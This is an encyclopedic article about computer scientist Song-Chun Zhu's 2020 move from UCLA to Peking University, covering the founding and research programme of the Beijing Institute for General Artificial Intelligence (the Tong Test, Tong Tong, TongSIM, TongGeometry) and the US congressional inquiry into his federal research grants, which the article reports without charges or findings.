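# Song-Chun Zhu's 2020 move from UCLA to China and the founding of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence

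## The move and the new institute, as recorded at the time

Song-Chun Zhu (朱松纯, or Zhu Songchun in Chinese order) is a computer scientist who works on computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with interpreting images. In September 2020, after eighteen years at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), he joined Peking University. He also became director of the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), a state-backed non-profit that aims to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability on most tasks. The Chinese term in the institute's name, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI". The move later led to a US inquiry into Zhu's federal research grants and to much coverage in China.

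### Career before 2020

Zhu comes from Ezhou, in Hubei province. He graduated from the University of Science and Technology of China in 1991 and received a doctorate from Harvard in 1996. His doctoral supervisor was the mathematician David Mumford, according to the author biography that the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln provides with one of his books. He then held short posts at Brown, Stanford and Ohio State. According to the CV on Peking University's *Song-Chun Zhu* page, he joined UCLA as an associate professor in 2002 and became a full professor in both statistics and computer science in 2006.

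In 2003 he and several colleagues won the Marr Prize, then the highest honour in computer vision, for work on image parsing, which breaks an image down into the visual patterns that make it up. The same curriculum vitae lists two honorary nominations for the prize, in 1999 and 2007. Peking University later wrote that Zhu had "three times" 问鼎 the Marr Prize, using an idiom that can mean either winning a title or contending for it.

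At UCLA, Zhu ran the Center for Vision, Cognition, Learning and Autonomy. DeRose (2017), in *Teaching Computers to See*, described one of its projects, a program called Image to Text that was meant to describe pictures and videos in words so that people could search footage as they search text. Zhu told DeRose that chess and similar symbolic tasks were "completely disconnected from reality", and that seeing was harder because it took so much common sense. In his view, a robot could beat a chess champion and still not think like a five-year-old. US defence and science agencies paid for much of this work.

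He had also worked in China for many years before he moved there. In 2005 he founded the Lotus Hill Research Institute in Ezhou, his home town, where technicians labelled the parts of millions of photographs so that vision programs could learn from them. His old UCLA page lists summer schools on vision and learning that he helped run in China between 2005 and 2012, the first three at Lotus Hill.

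Zhu spent 18 years at UCLA, from 2002 to 2020. Some accounts say 28 years, but that is his total time in the United States, counted from 1992, when he took up a fellowship at Harvard. In BIGAI's *迈向通用人工智能* ("Towards General Artificial Intelligence"), a 2026 recruiting brochure, Zhu writes that he came back after 28 years of studying, living and working in the United States.

### September 2020 and after

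Peking University already had an institute for Zhu to lead, the Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The university had set it up in April 2019 as an independent body directly under the university, according to its 2020 recruitment notice. In August 2020 the university appointed Harry Shum, the former head of artificial intelligence and research at Microsoft and a long-time acquaintance of Zhu, to chair the institute's academic committee.

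Zhu's appointment first appears in the record on Thursday 24 September 2020, when he attended a working meeting with Peking University's leadership. Bai (2020), in *Professor Zhu Song-Chun appointed dean of PKU Institute for Artificial Intelligence*, already calls him a chair professor and the newly appointed dean, so the decision must predate the meeting. Huang Ru, a vice president, reviewed the institute's work over the past year. Gong Qihuang, the executive vice president, promised comprehensive support and hoped that Zhu would bring the university closer to others in the field. Zhu offered to act as a bridge between Peking University and other universities. Bai's notice does not mention BIGAI.

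The university mentioned the new institute in a public statement the next day, which CCAS's *China-US*, a digest by an Indian research group, gives as 25 September. A few days later the South China Morning Post, the Hong Kong newspaper that carried *Artificial intelligence expert Zhu Songchun to return to China from US*, reported the statement. It said the university was working with the city of Beijing, the central government and other leading Chinese universities to set up a separate AI research institute, and that Zhu would help set it up. The statement gave no further details.

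The sources disagree slightly about when he arrived. According to BIGAI's brochure, he returned full-time in September 2020. But in *最强联合PLUS！北大清华通用人工智能实验班开启！*, a spring 2021 feature from Peking University on new undergraduate classes there and at Tsinghua, Zhu describes what he did after coming back "last October", and Li Wenxin, a deputy dean of the institute, also dates the start of Zhu's job to October. The university probably appointed him in September and he began work in October. The difference matters little, but it explains why both months appear in later accounts.

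BIGAI's starting date is harder to establish. *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives it as "late 2020". Zhu's curriculum vitae at Peking University also lists him as BIGAI's director from 2020. In the spring 2021 feature, however, Zhu says that after his return he drew up a research plan for general AI and began preparing the institute (筹建, a verb for work done before a formal founding). The institute was already providing research projects for students by the time of that feature, so it was working in some form within about half a year of the announcement. Neither its brochure nor the university's descriptions of it give a date of registration or opening. "Late 2020" is best read as the time when the project had a name, a director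 and official support.

### The posts and how they fit together

Zhu holds his main posts at three institutions. He is director of BIGAI. At Peking University he is a chair professor and dean of the Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which is responsible for coordinating AI research and teaching across the university and hiring for it. Peking University's *A New Practice for Undergraduate Program in General AI* (2021) says he established that institute, which cannot be right because it was more than a year old when he arrived. The university added a school of intelligence science in 2021, as Peking University's *Dean's Message* records, and Zhu became dean of that as well.

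He holds a chair professorship in basic science at Tsinghua University, the other leading university in Beijing. The reports of September 2020 and the list of 2020 appointments in his curriculum vitae do not include the post, but the university's feature of spring 2021 does. His most visible duty there in the documents is teaching, as he leads a class in general AI.

That class is half of the Tong Class (通班), a pair of undergraduate programmes that Zhu started at the two universities in 2021. He said starting them was the first thing he wanted to do on his return. While in the United States, he had admitted many students from Peking and Tsinghua, and had seen from their transcripts that AI made up only about 10 to 15 per cent of their courses. He also thought it would be very hard for China to build a research force by hiring from abroad alone, and that it would have to train its own researchers.

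Zhu and the teaching staff began designing the curriculum for the Peking University class in October 2020. He gave students a first lecture at the end of November, and by late January 2021 the programme had picked 26 students, who started that spring. They belong to Yuanpei College, the university's college for broad undergraduate education, but the Institute for Artificial Intelligence teaches them. The plan had seven core AI courses, four that combine AI with the humanities, social sciences and arts, and three practical ones. Students were to cover the six fields into which Zhu divides AI: vision, language, cognition, robotics, machine learning and multi-agent systems. The Tsinghua class is in the Department of Automation. Zhu presented it to students there on 14 April 2021, and the department planned to select 30 of them in the second term of their first year.

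The two universities were to lend each other teachers, and both classes could use BIGAI for research projects. BIGAI's brochure describes the division of work behind this arrangement. University professors, with their doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, pursue original ideas fairly freely. BIGAI, which is separate from the universities, does the engineering needed to combine the results into shared platforms and whole systems. Joint laboratories with companies then take the results to industry.

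In 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology approved a state key laboratory, a status for laboratories that work on national priorities. BIGAI and Peking University built it together, and Zhu directs it. Its Chinese name refers to "cross-media" general AI, meaning AI that works across sight, sound and language. Peking University calls it the National Key Laboratory of General Artificial Intelligence in English, and lists among its tasks a unified theory, large platforms for testing, and an operating system and programming language for general AI. In the same year BIGAI began a doctoral programme with Chinese universities, with support from the Ministry of Education. Each student has one supervisor at the university and one at BIGAI.

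Zhu runs BIGAI, the Peking University AI institute that works with it, and the laboratory they share, so he is largely on both sides of any agreement between the two institutes. That must make cooperation easier, but it also makes it hard for an outsider to tell which body did or paid for a given piece of work. The tie to Tsinghua looks looser. It consists of the chair, the class and a municipal laboratory for robotics and other embodied AI, which BIGAI runs with Tsinghua's Department of Automation.

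### Who backs BIGAI

Peking University's *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* (2022) and its fuller page of the same name (2023) both list the Beijing Municipal Government and the Ministry of Science and Technology as BIGAI's supporters, and Peking and Tsinghua as collaborators. BIGAI's brochure is more specific, crediting guidance from the city's Communist Party committee and government, support from the city's science and technology commission, and help from the Ministry of Education as well as the science ministry. Zhu had already thanked leaders of the ministry and the city in spring 2021.

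Foreign analysts agree. CSET describes the institute as "established with state backing", and *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank in Washington, names the same city government and ministry. Both may well be relying on the same Chinese texts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. But the state's backing is not in serious doubt, because BIGAI has advertised its official patrons for years and has no obvious reason to invent them.

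Both BIGAI and Peking University call the institute a non-profit "new-type research and development institution" (新型研发机构). This is an official Chinese category for research bodies separate from traditional universities and state academies. Governments hope these bodies will be freer in how they hire and organise work. Beijing had already used the category for an older institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. At an event for that academy, vice mayor Yin Yong said he hoped new ways of running an institute would draw top scientists from around the world and produce original results of international importance, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. BIGAI fits this pattern closely, since a well-known scientist from abroad leads it and it can draw students and staff from two neighbouring universities.

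The amount of money involved is unknown. Neither BIGAI's brochure nor the university's descriptions give a budget for the institute or specify whether "support" means grants, premises, computing power or salaries. The omission stands out because the brochure reports that one of the companies it promotes raised more than a billion yuan. Without a budget, comparisons between BIGAI and other AI laboratories have to rest on its staff and output.

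### The reasons Zhu gave in 2020

The main reason Zhu gave at the time was Peking University's strength in the humanities and social sciences. According to the full newspaper article, which the university reposted as *Artificial intelligence expert Zhu Songchun return to China from US* (2020), he had old friends and research partners at both Peking and Tsinghua, but this strength attracted him to Peking. He said the development of AI could not be separate from "philosophical exploration".

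There is no reason to doubt that he meant this. Four of the planned courses in the Tong Class combine AI with the humanities and arts, and in June 2021 he told Peking University that "We may act as the Confucius of robots." But this explains only why he chose Peking University over Tsinghua, not why he left Los Angeles, where he had a full professorship, a laboratory and American funding.

By spring 2021 Zhu was talking about the country more than the university. In a feature on the Tong Class, he said China had to contest the field of general AI for its security and its economy, and he called the field a main battlefield. He was explaining why China needed such a class, in a university publication that quotes Xi Jinping at the head of several sections, so his remarks are weak evidence of why he decided to move. The feature does show that the national argument was part of his public case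 for the work within months of his arrival.

The documents from those months do not record who first approached Zhu, when the talks began, or what terms the university and the city offered him. They do not explain why a university with an AI institute barely a year old needed a second one, though the division of labour that BIGAI later published suggests a plausible reason. They also omit how he left UCLA and what became of his projects there. His curriculum vitae still lists him as principal investigator of a US research programme on visual common sense that ran from 2016 to 2021, past the date of his move.

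## What BIGAI set out to build

On its English website, BIGAI says its mission is to pursue a unified theory of AI in order to "Create General Intelligent Agents for Lifting Humanity". An agent here is a system with a robotic or simulated body that perceives its surroundings and acts in them. The theory is meant to unite the six fields into which Zhu divides AI, most of which, in his view, separated in the 1980s.

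### Small data, big task

Zhu calls his approach "small data, big task". *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020), which he and his colleagues published a few months before the move, describes most deep learning as "big data for small tasks", in which engineers train a system on huge numbers of examples to do one narrow task, such as recognising faces. They wanted the reverse, a single system with enough common sense to do many different tasks after little training. They divided this common sense into functionality (what a thing is for), physics, intent, causality and utility (what an agent stands to gain), and called these the "dark matter" of vision because a picture does not show them directly.

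Zhu explains the difference with two birds. A parrot can repeat a sentence without connecting it to anything in the world, and he compares chatbots to parrots. A crow can achieve goals of its own. His example is a wild crow in Japan that found nuts it could not crack. Dropping them from the air did not work, so it left them on a road for cars to crush, but eating there was too dangerous. The crow then worked out how the traffic lights, cars and pedestrians were related. It perched on a wire above a crossing, dropped its nuts there, and walked out to eat when the cars stopped. Nobody had trained it on labelled examples, and a serious mistake would have killed it. Zhu adds that a crow's brain runs on 0.1 to 0.2 watts, compared with 10 to 25 watts for a human brain.

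His laboratory at UCLA built a program with a little of this ability. After one demonstration of someone shovelling earth, the program picked a spade from a set of tools for the same job. When the researchers left it only household objects, it picked a pan and then a cup. It also worked out where to hold each tool and which part should touch the earth. This is encouraging, but a test with a handful of objects cannot establish that the method works for tasks in general.

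Evolution shaped the crow's body and brain over a very long time, so the crow is not a pure case of learning from small data. Zhu accepts this. His argument is about what an animal learns in its own lifetime, using the body and brain it was born with. BIGAI therefore has to design the inborn abilities its systems start with, whereas the makers of large language models (programs that learn to predict text from enormous amounts of it) leave most of this to training. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about which approach is easier.

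### Three criteria and a framework

Zhu's three main criteria for general AI are that an agent can do an unlimited range of tasks, find new tasks without instructions, and choose tasks according to a system of values. *Brain in a Vat* (Ma, Zhang and Zhu, 2023) added a fourth criterion, that the agent has a world model, an internal picture of how objects and people behave. In the paper's Lego analogy, the world model supplies the bricks and the ways they fit together, and the value system selects what to build, such as a castle.

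Their argument for the first criterion is that if N tasks do not make a system general, one more will not either. This shows that any cut-off would be arbitrary, but not that a general system must handle an unlimited number of tasks. Any minimum number of grains in a heap is arbitrary too, yet a heap does not need infinitely many grains. It is also impossible to test a system on an unlimited number of tasks.

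The criteria about finding tasks and having values do more to distinguish BIGAI's aim. In *The Tong Test*, a paper Zhu co-wrote, Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) ask whether a household robot would ignore a crying baby if its makers had never trained it for that situation. They also ask whether it would throw away a hundred-dollar bill it found on the floor, or hand sharp scissors to a small child who asked for them. They argue that no set of rules can cover every such case, so the agent needs general values, such as a high value on human safety, from which it can derive tasks. They distinguish this from "value" in reinforcement learning, which means the reward an agent can expect from a situation if it follows a given policy. The agent they want would prefer tidiness to mess whatever it was doing.

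Zhu later put these ideas into a framework that BIGAI calls CUV. *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, his abstract for a 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, defines C as cognitive architecture, U as "potential functions" that represent skills, and V as value functions. A March 2025 article, which BIGAI reproduces in *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* ("Science magazine reports a Chinese team's AGI breakthrough"), gives slightly fuller definitions. In it, C is the machinery with which the agent reasons, learns and decides, U is its ability to understand and interact with its environment, and V is a hierarchy of internal values that motivates it. According to a note at the end of the Chinese text, BIGAI and Peking University supported the article, so it is better evidence of how they describe the work than of how well the work is going.

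Every AI system is then a point in a space with these three components, and learning moves the point. Peng and colleagues had only U and V, so C looks like a later addition. Zhu's abstract and the article define the components in words, without a formula for each or a way to measure the distance between two points. CUV is therefore more a way of organising research than a theory that can be used to derive predictions.

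### The Tong Test

The Tong Test is BIGAI's method for measuring U and V numerically. It takes place in a simulated world and borrows from developmental tests for infants. In one example from Peng and colleagues, a room contains a cup dangerously close to the edge of a table.

A computer first generates the room. It represents the scene as a graph of objects and their relations, with variables that change over time, such as the position of the cup. A task is a pair, T = (φ_initial, φ_target). Each φ is a set of states, because no two scenes are exactly alike:

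φ = {s | f_i(s) = t_i, i = 1, …, k}

Here s is a state of the simulated world. The functions f_i measure k features of that state, such as distances between objects, and the t_i are the values those features must have. In the cup example, φ_initial would contain every state in which the cup stands at the edge, and φ_target every state in which it stands somewhere safe.

The agent then enters the room without being told what to do. If it moves the cup, the examiners take this as a sign that it values safety. To test only its abilities, they can set the task themselves.

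The test scores an agent on six dimensions, each with five levels. Five are abilities (vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning), and the sixth is values, which run from survival needs through emotional and social values to the values of a group. Each task requires a certain level in each dimension. Cleaning a table, for instance, might need level 2 in vision, level 3 in motor skills, level 3 in reasoning and level 2 in values. The agent's level in a dimension is that of the hardest task it can complete, so the result is six numbers. The examiners generate new scenes each time so that an agent cannot succeed by memorising old ones.

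The value score is the most original part of the test and also the least reliable. A programmer could write a rule that sends the agent after any cup near an edge, and this one scene would not distinguish that rule from a general concern for safety. Varying the scenes helps but cannot fully rule out such hand-written rules. If a model lacks one of the tested abilities, the platform substitutes built-in programs, so the ability scores then partly measure the platform.

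In Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI*, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel calls such tests useful tools to play with but not "definitive measurement devices", because general intelligence, unlike temperature, has no precise definition. That seems fair. Peng and colleagues proposed the test but reported no results from it.

### Tong Tong and the measured results

In 2024 BIGAI presented Tong Tong, a simulated girl who looks three or four years old. BIGAI calls it the world's first AGI agent. It operates in a simulated environment with realistic physics, and Zhu says its own value system gives rise to its desires, plans and actions. In his 2025 abstract he calls it "self-conscious" and says its intelligence, as measured by the Tong Test, is equal to that of a child of three or four.

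He gives no scores there, no number of tasks and no results from real children. BIGAI also built the agent and the test. On this evidence, Tong Tong demonstrates what BIGAI means by a value-driven agent, but Zhu's statement is the only support for the claim about its mental age.

BIGAI has published measured results for other systems in similar surroundings. *TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which Zhu also co-authored, reports tests of 17 large models in a simulated home. Each model received images of the room and a written description of the objects in it, with their names, colours and positions. It responded with commands, such as moving to an object or picking it up, until it finished or ran out of time. The researchers wrote prompts for the models but did not retrain them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, averaging 24.53 out of 100 across eight kinds of task.

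| Task | Best score out of 100 | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting gifts | 69.06 | GPT-5 |
| Counting objects | 54.00 | o3 |
| Setting tables | 28.68 | GPT-5 |
| Tidying rooms | 23.22 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Building blocks | 12.50 | Doubao 1.5 |
| Packing luggage | 12.38 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Jigsaw puzzles | 8.00 | Grok 3 |
| Understanding buttons | 5.00 | Doubao 1.5 |

The pattern is consistent with Zhu's view that these models contain a lot of knowledge about objects but do badly when they have to handle them. A second test, in which ten models had to seat simulated guests who had preferences and quarrels, also supported this view. The best model averaged 47.8, and all ten did worst on preferences that depended on the layout of the room.

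There are reasons to be cautious about these scores. The best model scored only 54 for counting even with a written description of the objects, which is odd, and the prompts or the interface may have held the models back. Sun and colleagues give no human scores for the eight household tasks, and the table does not include Tong Tong. They did compare machines with people on other tasks. People cleared scattered paper balls from a set of rooms every time, while a program that had learned by trial and error did so in 60 per cent of runs. A person steering a simulated robot dog through a crowd scored 92.7 out of 100, and the better of two standard navigation programs scored 43.1. None of these programs was a large model, so these comparisons have little bearing on Zhu's dispute with the makers of large models.

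### Staff, and the use of language models

A 2023 outside study by CSET found that BIGAI had recruited some 30 top scientists trained at leading universities in the United States and Britain, several of them under US government programmes. In its summary, CSET also reports that the institute had premises for 1,000 staff, which is a capacity and not a head count. Both figures are now three years old.

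According to CSET, BIGAI was the only Chinese AI laboratory that openly made AGI its sole mission, and it chose not to build very large language models. Zhu considered them the wrong method and too expensive. CSET describes his alternative as research on brain cognition and neuroscience, though the Tong Test and TongSIM draw more on child psychology and computer graphics than on neuroscience.

BIGAI has used language models in some of its work. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) presents TongGeometry, a program that invents and solves geometry problems. Zhu is one of the paper's three corresponding authors. The program combines a rule-based prover with two language models that the team adapted, one to suggest extra points or lines to draw and the other to estimate how many steps remain. TongGeometry solved all 30 problems in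 a standard set from the International Mathematical Olympiad, each within 38 minutes on one consumer-grade computer. An average gold medallist solves 25.9 of them, and an earlier system, AlphaGeometry, solved 25. Without the language models, the rule-based part of TongGeometry solved 18. The team also submitted ten problems invented by the program to competitions. One appeared in a 2024 contest in Beijing, and two were shortlisted for a contest in the United States.

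This is a strong result but an awkward example of "small data, big task." The team started from only 196 existing problems, but it then ran 10,368 processor cores for 30 days to generate 6.7 billion more, which supplied the training data for the language models. The finished program does only geometry, so by Zhu's own definitions the project is close to big data for a small task.

A more direct attempt at a value-driven agent came in April 2026, from a team that did not include Zhu. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, built an agent called ValuePlanner that has no set task. Instead it has a weight for each of seven values, which they adapted from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Achievement is one, and "stewardship" of the home is another. Each action at time t serves the seven values by certain amounts, ΔV_t, and the agent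 tries to make the weighted total as large as possible:

total gain = Σ_t w · ΔV_t

where w is the list of weights. A language model proposes goals and criticises its own proposals. A conventional planning program then finds the actions that would achieve each goal, or proves that none exist. After each success the language model reconsiders the goals that remain.

The team tried ValuePlanner in ten scenarios, with five personalities that each started either rested and full or exhausted and hungry. It gained 17.08 points of value on average, against 11.91 for the best of four other methods. A language model awarded the points, but its scores correlated strongly with the judgements of 13 volunteers who compared pairs of runs. ValuePlanner did no better than the other methods at matching behaviour to the assigned values, scoring 0.80 against 0.81 for the simplest of them. A version that never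 reconsidered its goals gained 18.30 points, more than the full system. Results varied so much between runs that these small differences probably mean little, but ValuePlanner's lead over the other methods in total value is large enough to take seriously.

ValuePlanner only partly meets Zhu's criteria. It finds its own tasks, but people set the weights. It also cannot learn new uses for objects, an ability Zhu admires in the crow. Zhang and colleagues give the example of discovering that a bowl can serve as a lid.

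### The case against large models

*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang et al., 2025) quotes Zhu as saying that making existing large models bigger cannot produce general AI. He compares China's achievements with these models to climbing Everest when the goal is the Moon. In his view, the models are impossible to interpret, may leak data, have no cognitive architecture, and lack causal and mathematical reasoning.

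Other leading Chinese scientists share some of these doubts but draw less sweeping conclusions. Tang Jie, who founded the model company Zhipu, thinks that larger models still have a long way to go and that human-level AI will also need a body in the world. The Beijing city government, one of BIGAI's backers, has not committed to one approach either. The relevant part of its May 2023 plan for general AI has four items on large models and one on "new paths".

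The objection about mathematics no longer holds. In 2023 Ma and colleagues supported it with GPT-4's attempt at a 2022 Olympiad problem, in which the model found the right function but gave an invalid proof. They suspected that its good results in other exams came from memorising. In July 2026 AI systems from two Chinese companies got perfect scores on that year's Olympiad, as AFP reported in "AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest". In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof. The problem was a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, so a model could not have memorised the solution from a textbook.

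In another experiment that has aged similarly, they let two GPT-4 sessions talk to each other, starting from a remark about hot weather, and the conversation soon shrank to an exchange of thanks. They took this as a sign that language without experience of the world becomes circular. But OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution later came from about 10,000 AI agents that worked for 88 hours, according to Live Science's September 2026 report, "Why would you ruin your career?".

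Zhu's doubts about how AI models handle the physical world have held up better. The models tested in TongSIM date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the end of 2026, but newer models still have some trouble with what they see. "Humanity's First Exam" (Kelly et al., November 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, and errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers. The weakness is much smaller than Zhu's argument suggests, but it is roughly where he said it would be. The exam did not require models to act in a room, so it leaves much of his claim untested.

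Zhu's strongest available reply is that success at mathematics does not meet his criteria, because people chose the problems. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems before releasing 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in "New Math from OpenAI". A hungry crow finds its own problem and solves it on a fifth of a watt, without learning from text. On this view, a system could answer every question people gave it and still lack general intelligence.

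This is a reasonable view of what "general" should mean. But it no longer includes the claim that large models cannot reason, and ValuePlanner weakens the rest of the argument. If a language model can weigh values and pick goals when engineers ask it to, then it may wait for instructions because of how companies set it up rather than because of a limit on what it can do.

ValuePlanner also complicates Zhu's case on safety. In a 2023 discussion with Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, he proposed keeping agents in something like a cage and gradually loosening the limits on their abilities and values. He said people could control agents better if they could represent the agents' cognitive architecture explicitly. ValuePlanner's weights are explicit, but a language model reasons about them, and Zhu considers such models impossible to interpret.

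A direct test is more likely to settle the dispute than further argument. Researchers could put Tong Tong, a large model from late 2026 and a group of four-year-olds in the same newly generated rooms, give none of them instructions, and publish the scores.

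## The US inquiry into Zhu's federal grants

Much of the research that BIGAI took up had begun at UCLA with American public money. On 1 November 2023, Newsweek published an investigation by Didi Kirsten Tatlow, who found that the US government had given at least $30 million in grants for research that Zhu led. In January 2024, two House committees opened an inquiry, and a former government analyst later told Congress that he had warned the Pentagon about Zhu in 2019. Their published accounts contain serious allegations against Zhu but no report of a criminal charge, civil claim or official finding against him.

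### Newsweek's findings

The investigation ran in the print magazine two weeks later as *How the U.S. Funded China's AI Ambitions*. In it, Tatlow (2023) reported that Pentagon funding continued while Zhu set up a "parallel institute near Wuhan", took a post at a Beijing university whose main purpose is to support military research, and joined a Communist Party "talent plan".

The institute is probably Lotus Hill, since Ezhou is close to Wuhan. Zhu was open about it, and his UCLA web page listed the summer schools held there. But the later allegations are mostly about declarations, and mentioning an institute on a web page is not the same as declaring it on a grant application.

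Joni Ernst, a Republican senator from Iowa, gave Pentagon officials her mocking "Squeal Award" for April 2024 in a column about the case. The column, *Terminating AI Funding to Our Adversaries*, describes Zhu as an adviser at the Beijing Institute of Technology. The House committees say that in 2010 he joined the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese state programme that recruits researchers working abroad. Some members move to China, while others keep their foreign jobs and work in China part-time.

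### What the dollar figures mean

The $30 million is a total for research projects over about two decades, or roughly $1.5 million a year. Zhu did not receive it personally. Federal research grants normally go to a university, which spends them on students, staff, equipment and overheads. According to McKenzie (2024), in *Republicans Launch Research Security Probe into Former UCLA Scientist*, the Pentagon told Newsweek that many researchers had worked on the grants in question. Later accounts made it sound as if the money went to Zhu himself. The Washington Times (2024) wrote that he "collected" some $30 million, and lawmakers wrote in a letter it quotes that the agencies had awarded him the money.

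Ernst names the funders as the Army, the Navy, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. She dates their support from 2001, so the total may include money for work Zhu did before he joined UCLA. She quotes a description of the sum as "almost unheard of" for a statistics professor at a public university. That comparison is a little unfair, because Zhu was also a professor of computer science and ran a centre that built robots.

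The other figure, $1.2 million, is for two grants from the Office of Naval Research in 2021, the year after Zhu left. According to Ernst, one was for "high-level robot autonomy" and the other for robot platforms that could serve intelligence and surveillance systems. She says Zhu was the principal investigator, the scientist formally in charge, on both. The House committees describe the recipient only as a project "once led by" him.

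This difference matters more than the amount because, if Ernst is right, the Navy was funding research under someone who already ran a Chinese state-backed institute, whereas under the committees' wording the money may have gone only to colleagues who stayed in Los Angeles. Zhu's curriculum vitae partly supports Ernst's version, since it lists him as principal investigator of a US programme until 2021, but those dates may be the programme's rather than his own. The award records may also have kept his name after someone else took over.

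### The House inquiry

On 17 January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), announced the inquiry with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, and three of her subcommittee chairs. The five, all Republicans, wrote to the chancellor of UCLA, the director of the NSF and the defence secretary. Their announcement cites Newsweek for both dollar figures and for Zhu's posts in China, so it is not independent evidence for them.

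According to McKenzie, the letters asked for extensive information on Zhu's research and grants, and on policies for oversight and conflicts of interest. They also asked for details of any researchers with UCLA affiliations, or with NSF or Pentagon funding, who lived in China or had ties to the Communist Party.

The lawmakers' main charge was that the agencies had "ignored several concerning signs". Their example, Zhu's entry into the Thousand Talents Plan in 2010, is weaker than it looks because few people in Washington treated membership as a warning at the time. McKenzie dates the build-up of concern in Congress to 2019. A legal bar on funding members of "malign" recruitment programmes was due to start only in August 2024, almost four years after Zhu moved to Beijing. Membership alone therefore did not disqualify him, so the important question is whether he reported it.

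The agencies' public answers do not settle that question. The NSF told Newsweek that it became aware of the risks from Zhu's foreign affiliations "near the end range" of his funding, which could mean that he failed to declare them or that the NSF failed to look. After the letters arrived, Rebecca Keiser, the NSF's head of research security, told the Washington Times that the agency could identify undisclosed memberships and worked with its inspector general on them. She was describing general practice and did not say that the NSF had found that Zhu had any.

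The Pentagon had defended its funding to Newsweek by citing the benefits of recruiting top researchers from around the world, including China, and said its policies included "comprehensive disclosure requirements". In January 2024 it declined to answer the Washington Times's questions and said it would respond directly to members of Congress. UCLA did not respond to the newspaper, whose article includes no comment from Zhu.

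Ernst's column mentions another review, in which the Pentagon's inspector general was to calculate how much US defence money had gone to laboratories in China over ten years. The review might not cover the grants to Zhu's projects, since they supported work at an American university.

### The 2019 warning

The most detailed allegations come from Jeffrey Stoff, who worked in the US government for 18 years and later founded a non-profit group on research security. He addressed a subcommittee of the House science committee in *Written Testimony of Jeffrey Stoff*. The testimony probably dates from early 2025, because his data run to January of that year and he describes the defence authorisation act for 2025 as recently passed.

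Stoff says he helped identify Zhu during a wider government survey of US-Chinese work on AI and computer vision. In 2019 he gave "extensive information" about Zhu to the Pentagon's counterintelligence staff and senior leaders. As far as he could tell, they took no action before he left the government in 2021. If he is right, the Navy made its two grants about two years after the Pentagon was warned about Zhu.

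Stoff suspects that Zhu failed to list all his current and pending funding and commitments on grant applications. He says Zhu "appeared to divert" federally funded research to companies he had founded in China and the United States. American universities often license such research to their professors' companies, so the strength of that allegation depends heavily on what UCLA knew and had agreed to. Stoff also says Zhu held talent-programme appointments at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one of a group of universities known as the "Seven Sons of National Defence" for their weapons research.

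Stoff is much less definite about the law. He calls it "highly probable" that Zhu's activities "may have violated" grant rules, and says the work raised serious security concerns "even if he was not violating US law". He regrets that the government did not pursue civil or administrative remedies, which could have cut off Zhu's funding without a criminal case.

The conduct could have been lawful under the rules that Stoff describes elsewhere in his testimony. Since the 1980s, US policy has left fundamental research, meaning research that scientists publish openly, unrestricted unless the government classifies it. Congress had made only two exceptions for work with China. One covers NASA's money. The other, passed after Zhu had left, is in the defence act for 2025 and makes universities ineligible for Pentagon funding of fundamental research if they collaborate with certain Chinese bodies.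 A professor with Pentagon or NSF grants could therefore work with a Chinese defence university, provided he met the other conditions of his grants, including disclosure.

Stoff contrasts this with the case of a climate scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a federal agency. The government opened a criminal investigation in that case partly because federal employees may not also work for a foreign government. The scientist's Chinese contracts required him to bring chosen researchers into his laboratory, spend two months a year in China and credit a Chinese institution first on his papers. Zhu was not a federal employee, and Stoff does not set out the terms of his contracts. The claim that Thousand Talents members must transfer technology to China therefore describes the programme and does not establish what Zhu agreed to do.

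Stoff's evidence deserves some weight because he worked on the case before Newsweek wrote about it. But he left the government out of frustration at its inaction, and he now campaigns for stricter rules. His figure of more than $30 million matches Newsweek's, and he cites Newsweek on Zhu's work in China, so the figure may not be an independent count. The grant applications would be much better evidence than his recollection, since they would show what Zhu declared.

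### The atomic bomb comparison

The House committees also cited Zhu's own words against him, writing in their letter that he called the AI race equal "in military importance to the race for the atomic bomb". Newsweek describes the remark in similar terms. CSET reports that Zhu made a different comparison, telling state bodies that his project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", China's Mao-era programme to build nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite.

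Zhu made both comparisons in March 2023, in a proposal to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body he belonged to. ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at 'Two Sessions'* translates a Chinese report on the proposal into English. According to the translated report, Zhu said that AGI would have an influence equal to that of "the 'atomic bomb' in the field of information technology", and that China should raise AGI development to the level of a modern "two bombs, one satellite". He expected AGI to disrupt "military, industry, social governance, and cognitive confrontation", the last of which roughly means struggles over what people believe.

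The phrase "military importance" is therefore narrower than what he said. His comparison included the military, which he listed first, but it was about influence across a whole field of technology. CSET's wording is closer to the translation but not much milder, because the programme it refers to produced nuclear weapons.

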